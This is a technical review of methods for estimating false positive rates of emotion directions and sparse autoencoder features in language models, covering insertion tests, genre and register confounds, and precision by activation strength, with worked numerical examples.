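The comparison uses principal components, the axes along which the 171 directions differ most. At layer 31, the first axis runs roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and the second from calm to agitated ones. Hollowell correlated the emotions' positions on these axes with human ratings, which were available for 45 of the emotions.

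| Measure | Before any layer | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings of pleasantness (valence) | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human ratings of agitation (arousal) | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |

The vocabulary of the stories contains much of the arrangement of the emotions, including which ones are neighbors, but not arousal. Hollowell concludes that the network has to build arousal.

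These correlations describe how the directions lie relative to each other, so they can't be used to work out what share of a false positive comes from words. The directions built before the first layer could help measure that. Suppose an "afraid" direction at layer 31 wrongly activates on 100 passages from accident reports. Researchers could set a threshold for the early "afraid" direction that gives the same false positive rate on neutral text as the layer 31 direction, then run it on the same 100 passages. If it activates on 70 of them, vocabulary alone is enough to explain those 70, even if the later layers reached the same reading another way. Any explanation of the other 30 has to involve context.

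### The same words with a different meaning

Some experiments keep the vocabulary nearly constant and change what the passage means. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote templates in which only a number varies. In one, a user says they have just taken some amount of Tylenol for back pain, and the amount ranges from safe to dangerous. The emotion readings at the colon before Claude's reply changed with the number. Averaged word vectors can't easily explain this, because the other words stay the same. For this reason, Barenholtz names these experiments, along with steering, as the most likely source of evidence about the model itself.

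They also compared readings across layers for one such prompt. A cheerful user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. The early layers show no clear difference in the "terrified" reading at the digit that changes. In later layers the reading is higher for the dangerous 8,000-milligram dose, and the gap is largest at the colon before the reply.

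This result rules out the simplest lexical explanation, that the reading depends only on which words are present. Words may still have an effect, because a direction can respond both to the meaning of a dose and to the word "danger". A control for the numbers is a prompt in which the user has walked 1,000 or 8,000 steps, which changes the same digit without any danger. The "terrified" reading should not change between these two prompts if it responds to danger rather than to the number.

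The example also shows that a test of trigger words would miss some false positives. The user expresses delight, so if a high "terrified" reading is taken to mean that somebody feels fear, the reading on this message is an off-target activation, and no danger word caused it. A researcher could find that "risk" and "danger" have no effect on the reading and still see many false positives on text like this.

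#### Negation

In Sofroniew and colleagues' negation experiment, users say that they are or are not feeling an emotion, so the negated version includes the emotion word without the emotion. At the emotion word, the emotion direction's activation in the negated version falls to near zero only by the late layers. At "now", which ends the user's statement, the two versions differ even in the early layers, but at the colon before the reply they differ only in the later layers.

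Late-layer readings therefore handle denials well, but denials are an easy case because "not" explicitly cancels the emotion. "Risk-adjusted return" and "I'm afraid the shop closes at six" contain no such word, so the model has to infer the right sense of "risk" or "afraid" from context. Nobody has measured how completely the emotion reading drops when the model does this.

A related experiment found emotion readings on words that are not triggers. In each of 16 scenarios, two people feel different emotions and a later sentence refers back to both. At a word such as "her", the reading for that person's emotion is low in the early layers and rises in the later ones. Researchers who looked for trigger words by listing the tokens with the highest late-layer readings could therefore include pronouns by mistake. A crossed test would rule them out as triggers, since a pronoun should have no effect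 when nobody in the passage feels anything.

### Inserting words into neutral text

Sparse autoencoder features can be tested faster, without writing matched sentences. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied such a test to features that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers usually find these features by comparing activations on worked solutions and ordinary text. Worked solutions contain a lot of reasoning, but also many words like "wait" and "let", so a feature that responds only to those words would pass the comparison.

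The test has four steps:

1. For each model, layer and dataset, select the 100 features whose activations differ most between reasoning text and ordinary web text.
2. For each feature, find the tokens on which it has the highest average activation.
3. Insert a few of these into ordinary text. Ma and colleagues inserted three single tokens, or two pairs, or one sequence of three, and in some versions included the words that usually come before them.
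4. Compare the feature's highest activation in each text with and without the insertion, and keep the strongest effect across the ways of inserting.

The effect sizes here are Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. Across the main experiments, the insertion had at least a small effect ($d \geq 0.2$) on 45% to 90% of the features. If the activations are normally distributed, $d = 0.2$ means that a random text with the insertion has a higher activation than a random text without it only 56% of the time. At $d = 0.8$, the usual threshold for a large effect, this rises to 71%. Between 23% and 66% of the features had an effect of at least 0.8.

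#### Why sparsity may favor words

Ma and colleagues also offer an explanation for why features might latch on to words, using a simplified model. Suppose the activation on reasoning text is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is a cue that appears in every example, such as a recurring word, and $g$ is the part that varies from one example to the next. Its total length is about 1, spread at random over $k-1$ other directions. If the dictionary contains exactly these $k$ directions, the best sparse code shrinks each coordinate toward zero by half the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ and drops any coordinate smaller than that:

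$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(h_i)\,\max\left(|h_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right)$$

For example, if $a = b = 1$, $k - 1 = 100$ and $\lambda/2 = 0.3$, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.7 and keeps 49% of its squared length. The varying part has the same total length, but each of its 100 coordinates has a typical size of 0.1, well under the cutoff, so it keeps less than 0.3% of its squared length.

Fear plausibly has this structure, because frightened characters behave in many different ways but their hearts often race. The model's inventors offer it only as a motivation, since real dictionaries are less tidy. They don't discuss what it implies for emotion directions, which are built from average activations. The varying part averages to zero over many examples, so the direction also keeps only the shared cue. Researchers want this if the shared cue is the emotion itself, but if it is a racing heart,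 the direction has the same problem even without a sparse autoencoder.

#### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues used another language model to examine 248 of the features that did not respond to the insertions. The model generated a hypothesis about what activates each feature. It then wrote text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning text so that it shouldn't. Text without reasoning counted if it reached half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. By these criteria, none of the 248 features represented reasoning.

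That standard is demanding because the language model had up to ten rounds to find failures, and even a feature with a very low false positive rate on ordinary text could fail in a long enough search. The result shows that each of these features has false positives, but not how common they are. To estimate that, researchers would need a random sample of text, as in a sweep.

#### Applying the test to emotion features

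The insertion test can be used on emotion features with some changes. Adding "wait" to a text doesn't make it contain reasoning, but adding a word can sometimes make a text express emotion. If "terrified" is added to a sentence about a passenger, the sentence may now express fear, and a high activation would be correct. Labelers should reread the texts after the insertion, or the test should use only words that describe situations, such as "dark", "knife" and "risk".

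The test also needs a control for the insertion itself, which Ma and colleagues' comparison with untouched text doesn't provide. Random insertion produces sentences like "The library risk opens at nine," and the broken grammar might affect the feature. Inserting equally common words that don't activate the feature at the same positions would separate the effect of the danger words from the effect of the broken grammar. Researchers can then report the result as a false positive rate instead of a $d$. If a "fear" feature exceeds its threshold on 1% of passages with control words and on 9% with danger words, the danger words account for the difference of 8 percentage points.

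Wu, Wang and colleagues collected every feature that any of their emotion words activated, so inserting those same words should activate many of the features, largely because of how they were selected. Tests of features like these are more informative when they use words that weren't part of the selection.

The test can also overstate the problem, because inserted words lack a normal context. A feature may activate on a stray "danger" but stay inactive on "The ferry stops at Danger Point," where the context shows that the word is part of a place name. Insertion is best for screening thousands of features quickly, and those that activate can then be tested on natural sentences using the crossed design.

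## Testing genre, register and subject matter

A crossed test of "risk" changes only one word of a passage. Genre is harder to isolate, because a short story differs from a maintenance log in its characters, verbs and level of detail at once. Most emotion directions come from short stories, so an "afraid" direction may respond partly to storytelling. It may also respond to register, the style a writer adopts for a purpose and audience, or to subjects that frightened characters often face.

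### What subtracting the mean removes

Sofroniew and colleagues used the same 100 topics for every emotion, which cancels topic differences only if no stories are removed. Barenholtz used a smaller replication with one story per emotion and topic. The replication's creator had discarded hundreds of texts, almost all because they named the emotion. This left between 41 and 91 stories per emotion, so the emotions no longer shared the same topics.

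Balanced topics also leave in place whatever all the stories have in common. All 100 topics are about people in everyday life, and dozens of them involve somebody finding or discovering something. To see what happens to these shared properties, write the average activation for emotion $e$ as

$$\mu_e = n + a_e + g_e$$

where $n$ is what all the stories share, $a_e$ is the emotion, and $g_e$ is any style or subject that is particular to the stories for that emotion. Subtracting the mean over emotions gives

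$$v_e = (a_e - \bar{a}) + (g_e - \bar{g})$$

Style particular to one emotion's stories remains in that emotion's direction even though the shared part $n$ cancels. Second-person address is a plausible example. The prompt specified a mix of first-person and third-person narration, so "you" should occur mostly in dialogue. If characters reassure each other more in "loving" stories than in others, the "loving" direction will contain some second-person address, and a dishwasher manual that often uses "you" could raise the reading.

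An emotion direction can also pick up subject matter if topics aren't balanced across the passages used to build it. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) built a direction for pleasant versus unpleasant states from first-person, present-tense passages. Of the four passages it prints for absorption in a task and for contentment, two are set in a kitchen that smells of food. If fewer of the unpleasant passages are set in kitchens, recipes could score high on this direction.

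Canceling $n$ out of the formula does not make the direction $v_e$ perpendicular to $n$, so the dot product $v_e \cdot n$ can still be large. If it is, narrative prose shifts the "afraid" reading by a fixed amount, whatever the characters feel. Cleaning the directions against neutral dialogues may leave this shift in place, as it can with other offsets.

The shift matters when researchers build a direction from one genre and use it on another. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of synthetic legal testimony, built directions for 23 emotions from 2,875 short stories. The shift cancels out when researchers compare "afraid" readings on two testimonies, but not when they compare "afraid" with "angry" readings on one testimony. To compare the two emotions, they would first need to measure both directions on testimony in which nobody expresses emotion.

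Some researchers subtract the average activation on neutral texts instead of the mean over emotions. If the neutral texts are manuals and the emotional texts are stories, every emotion direction also includes the difference between the two genres. The neutral texts should therefore be stories too, ideally from the same prompts.

### One event in several registers

The most direct test is to write the same unemotional event in several registers and compare the readings. These versions are invented:

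| Register | Passage |
|---|---|
| Report | "The technician replaced the pump on 3 May, and flow returned to normal." |
| Short fiction | "Marta set the new pump in its bracket and tightened the bolts. Water moved through the pipe again." |
| Instructions | "Set the new pump in its bracket and tighten the bolts. You should see water moving through the pipe." |

Labelers should reread the versions, because writers tend to add feeling when they turn an event into a story. If the story says Marta sighs with relief, it no longer tests register.

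Adding passages that express fear gives a table of readings by genre and emotion. The readings below are invented averages for an "afraid" direction, with the same number of passages in each cell. The last two columns assume that the readings in each cell follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false positive rate on chats.

| Genre | No fear | Fear | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
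|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short fiction | 0.8 | 3.0 | 6% | 75% |
| News reports | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3% | 23% |
| Chats with an assistant | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1% | 18% |

Each cell average is the sum of an overall mean, a genre effect, an emotion effect and an interaction:

$$r_{ge} = m + G_g + E_e + I_{ge}$$

The overall mean is 1.2. Passages with fear average 2.0 and the others 0.4, so the emotion effects are +0.8 and −0.8. The genre averages are 1.9, 1.0 and 0.7, so the genre effects are +0.7, −0.2 and −0.5. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the overall mean and both effects from each value. For fiction with fear, it is 3.0 − 1.2 − 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.3. For the other two genres with fear, it is −0.2 and −0.1. The column without fear has the same interaction values with opposite signs.

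Squaring these effects and adding them over the six cells splits the variance between the cells:

| Source | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 6 × 0.8² = 3.84 | 68% |
| Genre | 2 × (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.5²) = 1.56 | 27% |
| Interaction | 2 × (0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.28 | 5% |

Emotion accounts for most of the variance, but the false positive rate is still six times as high in fiction as in chats. The drop in sensitivity from fiction to chats is just as serious. The direction detects three quarters of the fearful passages in fiction, the genre researchers would probably test it on, but fewer than a fifth of those in chats. Part of that drop comes from the interaction between emotion and genre, because fear raises the reading by 2.2 in fiction but only by 1.4 in chats.

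These shares apply only to the three genres tested, and adding poetry or source code would change them. They also exclude variation within cells. When that is included, emotion accounts for 33% of the variance between individual passages, genre for 13% and their interaction for 2%.

This calculation requires equal cells. If most of the fearful passages come from fiction, a direction that responds only to fiction will appear to detect fear. Barenholtz describes a similar problem with geography. About 96% of the variance in the latitude of places lies between countries, so a method can predict latitude very well from the country alone.

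### Vivid texts without people

Emotional writing also tends to be vivid. Keeman's AIPsy-Affect, the source of the vignettes without emotion words, includes 48 texts for testing whether a direction responds to vividness. They are third-person descriptions that match the emotional vignettes in length, sentence complexity and density of detail, but nothing is at stake for anyone. The subjects include a lathe machining brass and a vessel navigating coastal waters. If an "afraid" direction activates on both the terror vignettes and the lathe text, it may be responding to rich description.

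Keeman presents the collection as material for other researchers and reports no results on emotion directions. A search turned up no study that has used these 48 texts to test them. The closest result comes from Keeman's earlier study, which had 24 such texts. A probe trained to separate emotional vignettes from their neutral versions classified none of the 24 vivid texts as emotional. It gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the vignettes.

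That is good evidence that the probe was not just detecting detail. With only 24 texts, though, the true false positive rate could be as high as 12%. Even with no errors on all 48, it could still be as high as 6%. The probe was also trained on neutral examples, unlike most emotion directions.

The design also cannot distinguish a direction that responds to emotion from one that responds to vivid writing about people. The matched neutral versions have people in them but, as Keeman acknowledges, are plainer than the emotional vignettes. The 48 vivid texts are detailed but leave out relationships and anything that matters to a person. A direction that responds to vivid writing about people would therefore activate on the emotional vignettes and stay low on both sets of controls. Testing for this would require vivid scenes in which people do something routine, such as two cooks preparing vegetables.

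A high reading on the vivid texts would also need a follow-up, because their vocabulary could cause it. The sentiment program VADER scored these texts differently from the plain neutral ones because of technical words such as "error" and "block".

### The same emotion in six subjects

AIPsy-Affect also avoids tying any emotion to a single subject. It has four vignettes for each combination of eight emotions and six subjects: financial betrayal, professional violations, medical or institutional failure, caregiving, inheritance, and public witness. Money trouble, for instance, appears in vignettes about grief and admiration as well as rage.

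Suppose an "afraid" direction activates strongly on terror vignettes about hospitals. It should also activate strongly on terror vignettes about inheritance if it tracks fear, or on hospital vignettes about grief and admiration if it tracks hospitals. Keeman expanded the grid from three subjects to six because, with few subjects, a feature that responds to financial betrayal is easy to mistake for an emotion feature.

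The 32 neutral texts on each subject are useful for testing false positives because they keep the subject and remove what makes it emotional. If a direction activates on 8 of the 32 medical texts and on none of the 160 others, the medical subject matter is very likely the cause. Smaller differences would be hard to detect, since a direction that activates on none of a subject's 32 texts could still have a true activation rate of 9% on that subject.

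The grid provides little evidence about genre, because one author wrote all the texts as short third-person prose. Second-person address, first-person narration and non-narrative text need separate tests.

Keeman's earlier study offers some evidence that the kind of text strongly affects activations. It compared crowdworkers' texts, which contain emotion words, with a psychologist's vignettes, which don't. In four of six models, the activations grouped more strongly by set of texts than by emotion. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the silhouette score, which measures how much better each text fits its own group than the nearest other group, was 0.133 for the sets and 0.038 for the emotions. Scores tend to fall as the number of groups rises, so comparing two sets with eight emotions somewhat favors the sets. The sets also differ in authorship and emotion vocabulary, so the result can't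 be attributed to style alone.

### Where the top passages come from

Checking for genre effects takes less work in a sweep, because every document comes with a source. Hollowell compared each source's share of the highest-scoring passages with its share of the corpus's tokens. The two roughly matched, and no source dominated. The LMSYS chatbot conversations had a slightly lower average reading than the other sources, even though they contained many of the highest-scoring tokens.

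This is weak evidence against genre effects. Before scaling, the 171 directions sum to zero, so a genre that raises some readings must lower others, and the effects tend to cancel when results for all the emotions are combined. Checking each emotion separately would be more informative, but Hollowell gives no per-emotion lists because they depend too much on a few extreme documents. The sources also don't correspond to genres, since the Pile alone contains academic papers, computer code and web pages. Labeling a random sample of documents by genre and computing each direction's average reading in each genre would avoid both problems.

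Hollowell's results for individual directions suggest that register has some effect. The four directions with the largest gaps from ordinary text are "playful", "lazy", "amused" and "sleepy", and Hollowell describes all four emotions as having a distinctive register.

The gap compares fiction with ordinary documents, so some of it could come from the genre. If $\bar{\mu}$ is the average activation over all the stories, $m$ the average over ordinary text, and $u_e$ the direction scaled to unit length, the gap before dividing by the spread is

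$$(\mu_e - m)\cdot u_e = \lVert v_e \rVert + (\bar{\mu} - m)\cdot u_e$$

The first term is the length of the direction, which measures how far the stories for one emotion lie from the other stories. The second is the shift from ordinary text to fiction. Hollowell reports that "playful" is among the longest directions and that "troubled" and "upset", which have two of the smallest gaps, are among the shortest. "Playful" stories lie far even from other stories, so the shift to fiction probably doesn't explain the whole ranking.

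Some texts may activate an emotion direction because of how they are written. To test "sleepy", researchers could compare slow, quiet prose about a pond with nobody near it to a brisk police report about a driver who kept nodding off. A direction that tracks sleepiness should activate more strongly on the police report. "Playful" is harder to test this way because a playful style usually means that the writer is being playful, in which case the direction would be right to activate.

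### Directions from different corpora

Building the same direction twice from different texts can also reveal genre effects. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, each write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. They extracted directions from each model with each set of stories, and correlated the directions' first two principal components with human ratings of pleasantness and agitation. The table shows the highest correlation at any layer.

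| Model | Stories by | Pleasantness | Agitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The choice of stories hardly affects the result for pleasantness, but Gemma's stories roughly double the correlation for agitation in both models. Apertus also does better with Gemma's stories, so the difference can't be explained by each model doing best on its own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and bodily signs of agitation, but they have not checked this. With only nine stories per emotion, chance differences between the two sets could also contribute.

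The published formula for these directions removes components found in neutral stories but does not subtract the mean over emotions. This should not affect the correlations, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean anyway. But it would affect readings taken with the directions, which all still contain much of what the stories share.

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), Xing, Liu and colleagues compared emotion directions derived from three sets of stories and four sets of images, using three models that process both text and images. They measured how similar the arrangement of six emotions was between two sets of directions. The median similarity was 0.95 for different models with the same source and 0.66 for the same model with different sources, so the source mattered more than the model.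 But photographs differ from stories far more than one kind of text differs from another, so the effect of text genre may be smaller.

Within a model, text-derived and image-derived directions for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, but steering with the text directions changed how the models interpreted faces about as well as steering with the image directions. Two directions that steer equally well may therefore give quite different readings.

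Hollowell notes that the evidence on text is mixed, since Maheswaran and Desarkar found that emotion directions from different datasets could replace each other with little loss. Rebuilding Hollowell's directions from human writing, or from stories by a model other than Claude, remains an open experiment. Khan and colleagues have already built directions from 7,417 Reddit comments instead of fiction. Testing story-based and comment-based directions for the same emotion on the same neutral corpus would show which false positives depend on the text used to build the directions.

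### Reading a story or writing one

Emotion directions can also change with how researchers collect the activations. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared activations collected while a model reads a passage describing an emotion (comprehension mode) with activations from the middle of a story the model writes (generation mode). Jeong ranked all pairs of emotions by how similar their directions are, then correlated the rankings from different procedures. A correlation of 1 means the rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

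| Comparison | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and generation | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Generation with eight settings changed | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Generation at 16-bit and 8-bit precision | 0.215 | 0.527 |

For comparison, results from five model families agreed at 0.74 to 0.92 when Jeong used the same comprehension procedure for all of them. Changing the procedure therefore made far more difference than changing the model.

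The two procedures in the first row also used different layers, token positions and baselines, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reading versus writing. The eight settings in the second row include the number of prompts and samples, the layer, and whether to subtract a neutral baseline or the overall mean. Jeong changed them all together, so it is unclear which matter.

Noise may explain much of the second row. One of the two runs used a single prompt and one sample per emotion. The other used five prompts with ten samples each but always chose the most likely next token. This normally produces the same text every time from a given prompt, so the run may have had only five distinct stories per emotion. Interpreting the low correlations requires repeating each procedure with new stories and measuring how closely its old and new results agree.

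None of these comparisons measures false positives. Two directions that arrange the emotions differently could still have similar error rates on neutral text. Until someone tests this, the false positive rate of an "afraid" direction built from stories a model read should not be assumed to hold for one built from stories it wrote.

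## How precision changes with activation strength

A false positive rate counts every reading above the threshold equally, whether it is barely above or ten times as high. If most of the errors are barely above, a single precision figure will be too low for strong readings and too high for weak ones. Researchers can check this by estimating precision separately for each range of activation strengths, such as each decile.

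### Estimating precision in bands

For an emotion feature, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the feature over a corpus, collect every activation above zero, and divide the activations into bands.
2. Draw the same number of activations at random from each band.
3. Label the texts without showing the labelers how strong the activations were.
4. Multiply each band's precision by the band's share of all activations, and add up the results.

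Here is an invented "fear" feature with 100 labeled activations in each of three bands:

| Band | Share of activations | Precision | Average strength | Share of total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 30% | 1 | 32% |
| Medium | 25% | 70% | 4 | 45% |
| Strong | 5% | 98% | 10 | 23% |

If $w_b$ is a band's share of the activations and $P_b$ its precision, overall precision is

$$P = \sum_b w_b P_b = 0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.98 \approx 43\%$$

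Of the 300 labeled activations, 198 (66%) are correct. This unweighted figure overstates precision across all activations because a third of the sample comes from a band that holds only 5% of them.

Equal sampling is still worthwhile, because a plain random sample of 300 would include only about 15 strong activations. Even if all 15 were correct, the 95% interval for that band would reach down to 80%. With equal sampling, 98 correct out of 100 gives an interval of 93% to 99%. Equal sampling slightly widens the margin on the overall figure, from about 5.6 to 6.7 percentage points either way.

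Researchers can also weight by activation mass, which means counting each activation in proportion to its strength. With $m_b$ as a band's average strength,

$$P_{\text{mass}} = \frac{\sum_b w_b m_b P_b}{\sum_b w_b m_b} = \frac{0.21 + 0.70 + 0.49}{0.70 + 1.00 + 0.50} \approx 64\%$$

So 43% of the feature's activations fall on fearful text, and these carry 64% of its total strength. (The formula assumes that correct and incorrect activations within a band are equally strong on average. In wide bands, it is better to use the strength of each labeled activation.)

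Measured precision also depends on how the bands are chosen. Bands of equal width usually leave very few activations at the top, so each band's share of the activations needs to be reported. Deciles each hold 10% of the activations, so a plain average of their precisions is weighted correctly, but the top decile can cover a wide range of strengths. In the example, it would combine the strong band with a fifth of the medium one, and its precision of about 84% would hide the strong band's 98%.

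Raising the threshold to exclude the weak band would increase precision from 43% to 75%. It would remove 87% of the false positives, but also 48% of the correct activations.

### The Arabic-script feature

The best-known measurement of this kind is in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a very small, one-layer language model. One feature was active on text in Arabic script. The script has its own range of character codes, so a program can label it without human judgment. For each token, the researchers estimated how much more likely it was in Arabic-script text than in the dataset as a whole.

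Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Precision was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% at activations above 5.

The 25% precision when the feature is barely active is almost 200 times the base rate. Activation at that level multiplies the odds of Arabic script by a Bayes factor of about 260, and activation above 5 multiplies them by about 38,000. If an emotion feature had the same Bayes factors and the emotion occurred in 2% of the text, its precision would be 84% even when it was barely active. Precision in a band therefore depends on the base rate, as overall precision does, so comparing two features band by band requires knowing how common each concept is.

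Some of the errors in the weak bands may be labeling errors. To label text for a feature that responds to DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues used a program that recognized only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G, so it rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space. In a sample of cases where the program's label conflicted with the feature's activation, the activation was correct in all but two. The conflicts were concentrated at low strengths. The same could easily happen with emotions, since borderline passages are hard to label and likely to produce weak activations. Two labelers per passage would help show how much of the decline in precision is real.

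Precision at low strengths also varied between training runs. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random starting point and found an Arabic-script feature in it too. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but the second feature was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. A precision curve therefore describes only one feature in one dictionary, and another "fear" feature may have a different curve.

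For concepts that no program can label, one of the researchers scored examples by hand, without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. The examples were drawn from 11 intervals of equal width between zero and each feature's maximum activation. The scores covered 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. Examples from stronger intervals fitted the overall interpretation better than those from weaker ones. The researchers sampled the whole range because many neurons with several unrelated meanings appear to have only one when people look only at the top examples.

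Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and classed a feature label as weakly supported if its only evidence is a selection of activating examples. They ask for labels to be tested by making predictions on unseen texts, preferably including near misses.

### Graded scores for abstract features

*Scaling Monosemanticity* extended the analysis to a full-sized model, where concepts are more abstract and harder to label yes or no. Templeton and colleagues chose four features that were straightforward to interpret: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure. They took about 1,000 activations of each from the training data and had Claude 3 Opus score how well the interpretation fitted the text, with some manual checks.

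| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole context |
| 1 | Related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the activating text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the activating text, or related to the context near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the activating text |

Strong activations all scored as highly consistent with their feature's interpretation, and scores fell as activations weakened. The bridge feature also activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature also activated weakly on assembly instructions about which holes to put parts through.

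These scores measure relevance, so researchers must choose a passing score to calculate precision. A "fear" feature that activates on an accident report might get a 2, because accidents are related to fear. Whether a 2 counts as correct depends on the claim the researchers fixed beforehand.

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the decline, with different consequences for emotion features. The model might use activation strength to represent confidence, so that a weak "fear" activation would mean "possibly fear" and low precision would be appropriate. The feature might respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas, which would call for a broader label, such as "fear or danger". The written interpretation could also be slightly wrong, with the error showing mainly at low strengths. The autoencoder may not separate features cleanly, or features that are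 not quite perpendicular may interfere with each other. Weak activations would then be partly noise, and the natural fix would be a higher threshold.

Researchers could distinguish a label that is too narrow from interference by looking at what the errors have in common. If the weak false positives of a "fear" feature are mostly accident reports and safety warnings, the label is too narrow. If they have no common theme, interference is more likely.

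### Whether weak activations matter

Templeton and colleagues were not very concerned about very weak activations, which they expect to mean little. They observed that rounding these down to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. Their main argument is that the largest activations affect the model's behavior most. Bricken and colleagues made the same argument in 2023, using a plot weighted by activation strength in which most of the Arabic feature's total activation came from Arabic-script text. The argument is solid for a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, but they concede that it rests on conjectures and heuristics for larger models.

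A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, argues that the features' names don't fit most of their activations. By Anthropic's own scores, the typical text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The post estimates roughly, by eye from the published graph, that the name fits less than 10% of the activations. The graph does show that weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones. The post adds that using a "code error" feature to shut a system down would cause too many false alarms, and that raising the threshold to avoid them would let real errors through.

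In reply to the post, a commenter argues that strength matters because removing small activations harms a model's predictions less than removing large ones, and proposes weighting by activation mass. But the commenter adds that the model may still use the weak activations in other computations, so a name that fits only the strong ones leaves part of the feature's role unexplained.

Both sides can be right about the same feature. In the invented example, the median activation is in the weak band, where 70% of the activations are wrong, but 68% of the total strength is in the other two bands. Mass weighting is suitable for estimating what a feature mostly contributes to the model, but not for an alarm that goes off at a fixed threshold, because a false alarm at strength 2 wastes as much time as one at strength 10. Evaluating such an alarm requires the precision of all activations above the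 threshold, counted equally.

### Newer evidence from transcoders and neurons

Part of the imprecision at low strengths comes from the measurement tool. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with transcoders in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. An autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder learns to predict the output of a component, such as an MLP, from its input. Both use a sparse dictionary.

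A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from 40 activating texts, four from each of ten quantiles of activation strength. The same model then judged whether new texts matched the explanation, using 50 on which the feature was active (five from each quantile) and 50 on which it wasn't. Accuracy on the active texts in a quantile is the share that the model matched to the explanation, which estimates the feature's precision at that strength. This accuracy fell toward the lower quantiles for both autoencoders and transcoders, but more slowly for transcoders. In one comparison on Pythia 160M, accuracy over all 100 texts was 70.2% for autoencoders and 78.7% for transcoders, compared with 50% for guessing.

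Each quantile has around 2,500 judged texts, five for each of about 500 features. The full set is large enough for an average curve, but five texts are far too few to describe a single feature, because its accuracy in a quantile can only move in steps of 20 percentage points. These dictionaries were also trained on MLP outputs, while most emotion features come from the residual stream, where the curves may differ.

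#### Neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons, the hidden units of a model's MLPs, seemed to respond to unrelated things. Templeton and colleagues found that the activations of randomly chosen features were significantly more specific than those of neurons in the previous layer. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presented as a working hypothesis, argues that most neurons are understandable and that researchers misread the classic evidence to the contrary. According to inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the essay claims that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. A study that groups a neuron's activations by strength should also separate the poles, since taking absolute values would mix two possible jobs.

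The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), directly tests weak activations by setting all but the most strongly activated neurons in each layer to zero on each token. The test used a Qwen model that runs only some of its subnetworks on any token. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the subnetworks that ran (7.8%) raised the model's loss, or average prediction error, by only 2.9%.

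This supports the argument that weak activations contribute little, at least for neurons in that model. But inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that smaller ones need a much larger share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased. Several studies of emotion features use Gemma models, where more than the strongest few percent of activations may matter. The experiments also measure prediction, and a weak activation with little effect on the next word can still trigger a monitor.

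In November 2026, in research for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of when this neuron activates does not mention John.

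That neuron looks imprecise when labeled by its input, because passwords and Gospels have nothing in common, but it is consistent when labeled by its output. Similarly, an emotion feature that promotes the word "nervous" might activate on both a description of an anxious passenger and a textbook chapter about the nervous system. Its output would be the same in both cases, but the textbook would be a false positive for anyone using the feature to detect anxiety in the text.

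### Whether the strongest emotion readings are the most precise

All of these results concern sparse features, transcoders or neurons. For emotion directions, it isn't safe to assume that precision keeps rising with strength.

It does under the normal curves used earlier to estimate sensitivity. With a gap of $d$ standard deviations and a base rate of $\pi$, the odds that a token with reading $t$ belongs to emotional text are

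$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\; e^{\,dt - d^2/2}$$

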